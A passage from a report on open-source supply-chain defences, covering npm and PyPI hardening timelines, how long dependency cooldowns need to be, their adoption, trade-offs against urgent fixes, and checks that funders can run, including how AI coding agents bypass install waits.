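| October 2025 | Shorter token lifetimes | No |
| November 2025 (planned) | End of npm's oldest type of token | No |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing | Yes |
| June 2026 | 72-hour freeze after a change to a high-impact account | No |
| By July 2026 | Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before proposing a new version | Projects can opt out |
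| July 2026 | Install scripts off in npm 12 | Projects can allow them |
| August 2026 (planned) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer change accounts | No |
| October 2026 | Unused trusted publishing configurations expire | No |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer publish directly | No |

GitHub also changed its build system so that, by default, workflows no longer fetch strangers' code in the situations that attackers most often exploited. Untrusted workflows can no longer write to the shared cache. The TanStack attacker relied on such a cache. InfoQ notes that the automatic changes are moderate, while the strongest protections, trusted and staged publishing, remain optional.

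There appears to be no published estimate of how many attacks any of these rules prevented. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* counts more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, up from about 6,200 the year before, but better detection also raises that count. Most of the npm tokens that leaked in the wave of November 24, 2025 still worked when Wiz checked them, either because npm was late in ending its oldest tokens or because the leaked tokens were newer.

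Funders have paid for people and tools. PyPI has given away hardware keys and hired a security engineer, and the foundation behind it received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security, according to *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* mentions the fourth session of the company's Secure Open Source Fund, which combined funding with expert guidance and security tools.

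The effects of these protections are also mostly unmeasured. The best evidence is still the npm simulation by He and colleagues, which assumed that reviewers never miss a bad update. An audit helps less against account theft, because it finds flaws in the code as of one date and doesn't protect the publishing account. A funder worried about worms would do better to pay for a few days of a maintainer's time to delete old tokens, set up staged publishing and fix the release workflow.

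### How long a cooldown needs to be

A cooldown works if someone removes the bad release before the wait ends. The table gives removal times for well-known cases.

| Bad release | Time available |
|---|---|
| *keyv*, August 2026 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| *chalk*, *debug* and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours |
| Mistral's packages, May 2026 | About 3 hours |
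| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours |
| Postman's packages, November 2025 | Almost 11 hours |
| The credential stealer on PyPI | More than 3 years |

The axios time comes from Google and the Nx time from *Dependency cooldowns*. A one-day wait would have avoided the first six cases with at least half a day to spare. Waiting three or seven days gives more margin for weekends and slow discoveries, but that margin wasn't necessary in any of these six cases.

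The list is biased toward attacks on popular packages, which many people watch. He and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages stayed up for an average of 209 days, probably because most were obscure. A cooldown doesn't help an agent that invents a package name if an attacker registered that name a month earlier.

Adventures in Nodeland reports that one of OpenAI's build workflows downloaded the malicious axios release, so the company had to replace the certificates that sign its Mac applications. OpenAI blamed a reference that could change to point to new code and the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

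Few projects choose a cooldown on their own. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. In the ten months after the cooldown option appeared, 135 (9.2%) turned it on, most often with a seven-day wait. None of the 135 dropped it entirely. They had a median of 360 contributors, against 179 for the rest, so the projects that adopted a cooldown tended to be those that already had more people to maintain them.

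These defaults often do not cover agents. Sharma and colleagues point out that Dependabot proposes updates to code that a developer has already pushed, so its default does not apply when an agent adds a package on a laptop. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* notes that pnpm 11 waits a day by default, whereas npm does not wait unless someone turns the setting on. An agent that runs `npm install` therefore usually installs new releases without a wait. A company can fix this by setting the wait on its internal mirror, where the agent cannot change it.

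### One default or a list of accounts

A cooldown prevents roughly *u* × *a* of the loss from malicious releases, where *u* is the share of installs that wait and *a* is the share of the loss that comes from releases someone removes in time. Hardening selected accounts prevents *s* × *e*, where *s* is the share of the loss that starts at those accounts and *e* is the share of it that the protection removes. The cooldown prevents more when

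*u* > *s* × *e* ÷ *a*

Securing the accounts with the greatest reach would have prevented ChainDrop and perhaps the TanStack attack, two of the seven waves compared earlier. If every wave did equal damage, *s* is at most 29%. Assuming those accounts are perfectly protected and *a* is 90%, the cooldown prevents more damage than securing them once 32% of installs wait. If those two waves caused half of all the damage, the threshold rises to 56%.

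An optional cooldown with 9% uptake falls well short of either figure, while a default cooldown that most people keep would exceed both. A default also covers packages like Tensorlake's, which no ranking would have picked.

Whether to apply other protections everywhere or selectively depends on the burden they impose. A three-day wait inconveniences each user only a little, so a registry can apply it to everyone. Approving every release or reviewing every update takes a maintainer's time, so it makes sense to start with the packages that matter most. PyPI introduced two-factor authentication this way. Extra protection for selected packages is still useful when a wait is the default, because patient attackers can outlast any wait.

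### Who installs first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a cooldown works only because other people install new releases first and get hacked. If everyone waited, nobody would report the malware, and it would reach everyone when the wait ended.

However, scanners can check packages that nobody has installed. In the TanStack, *keyv* and Tensorlake attacks, security companies flagged the bad releases within minutes. npm started removing the *keyv* releases 64 minutes after the first one appeared. For attacks like these, a cooldown mainly gives the registry time to act on releases that have already been flagged, so it works just as well if everyone waits.

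The objection still holds for malware that scanners miss. Someone has to run that code to see what it does, and an attacker who knows how long the wait is can program the malware to stay inactive until it ends. Registries or security companies, instead of early users, could be the first to run new releases, using isolated test machines with fake credentials.

The same essay proposes that registries hold new releases themselves. Debian, a Linux distribution, makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A similar upload queue would protect one-off commands such as `npx`, which project settings often miss. The registry could also notify every maintainer of a package that a release is waiting, so an owner who had not made it would know at once that something was wrong. The drawbacks are that ordinary bug fixes would arrive later and the registry would need staff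 to let urgent ones through. *Package managers need to cool down (2026)* describes a smaller version for Ruby, a community-run package server that applies the wait for users who ask for it.

### Urgent fixes

A cooldown that blocks malware also delays fixes. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* gives an example from Python in which the installer skips a same-day fix because of the cooldown. The company's audit tool, which has no cooldown, then reports the flaw and stops the build until somebody steps in.

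If a company applies 50 security fixes a year and exempts none of them from the wait, a one-day wait adds 50 days of exposure to known flaws and a seven-day wait adds 350, counting each package separately. One day would have been enough for all six popular packages in the table, so a short wait looks like the better choice for anyone who can't exempt fixes.

Exempting security fixes from the wait is better still. Dependabot's default three-day wait doesn't apply to security updates, and a few of the projects Tanaka and colleagues studied exempt cryptographic libraries. The exemption should depend on a published advisory rather than the package's own release notes, because an attacker who controls the package can write those. It will still miss fixes whose importance nobody has announced yet.

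### Checks for a buyer or funder

Anyone who pays for protection should remeasure reach regularly, perhaps every three months, because agents can switch libraries when a new model comes out. For each account on the list, the new measurement should include every repository and workflow that can publish for it. A trusted publishing configuration that points to a repository the project no longer owns should go to the top of the list.

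Account recovery needs a practical test. With the maintainer's agreement, a tester can pretend to have lost the maintainer's hardware key and try to get back in using only what an attacker could obtain. The tester should check when the email domain expires, where the recovery codes are kept, and who would notice a warning message sent on a Friday evening. If an attacker could get in by buying the expired domain for eight dollars and resetting the password, the hardware key adds little protection.

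Time to removal shows whether registries and hosts are getting faster at removing bad versions. For each incident, a company can record when the bad version appeared, when someone first flagged it, when the registry removed it, and when the company's machines last installed it. The time from appearance to flagging shows how quickly the bad version was detected, and the time from flagging to removal shows how quickly the registry responded. If a machine installed the version after its removal, it probably came from a mirror or a saved copy. A company can also publish a harmless new package on its internal registry and have its agents try to install it through `npm`, `npx`, `pip` and `uvx`. Any command that succeeds at once bypasses the cooldown.

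The last check is whether risk has moved to another node. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) describes five attacks over two days in May 2026 that came through different parts of the software pipeline, including an editor extension with 2.2 million installs, a PyPI package, build workflows and an npm worm. A funder who had secured only npm accounts would have stopped few of them. After each round of spending, the funder should lower the estimated chance of compromise for the hardened nodes, run the ranking again, and ask what an attacker would now try first. If that is a build system or an extension that isn't on the list, the funder should add it before adding another account.
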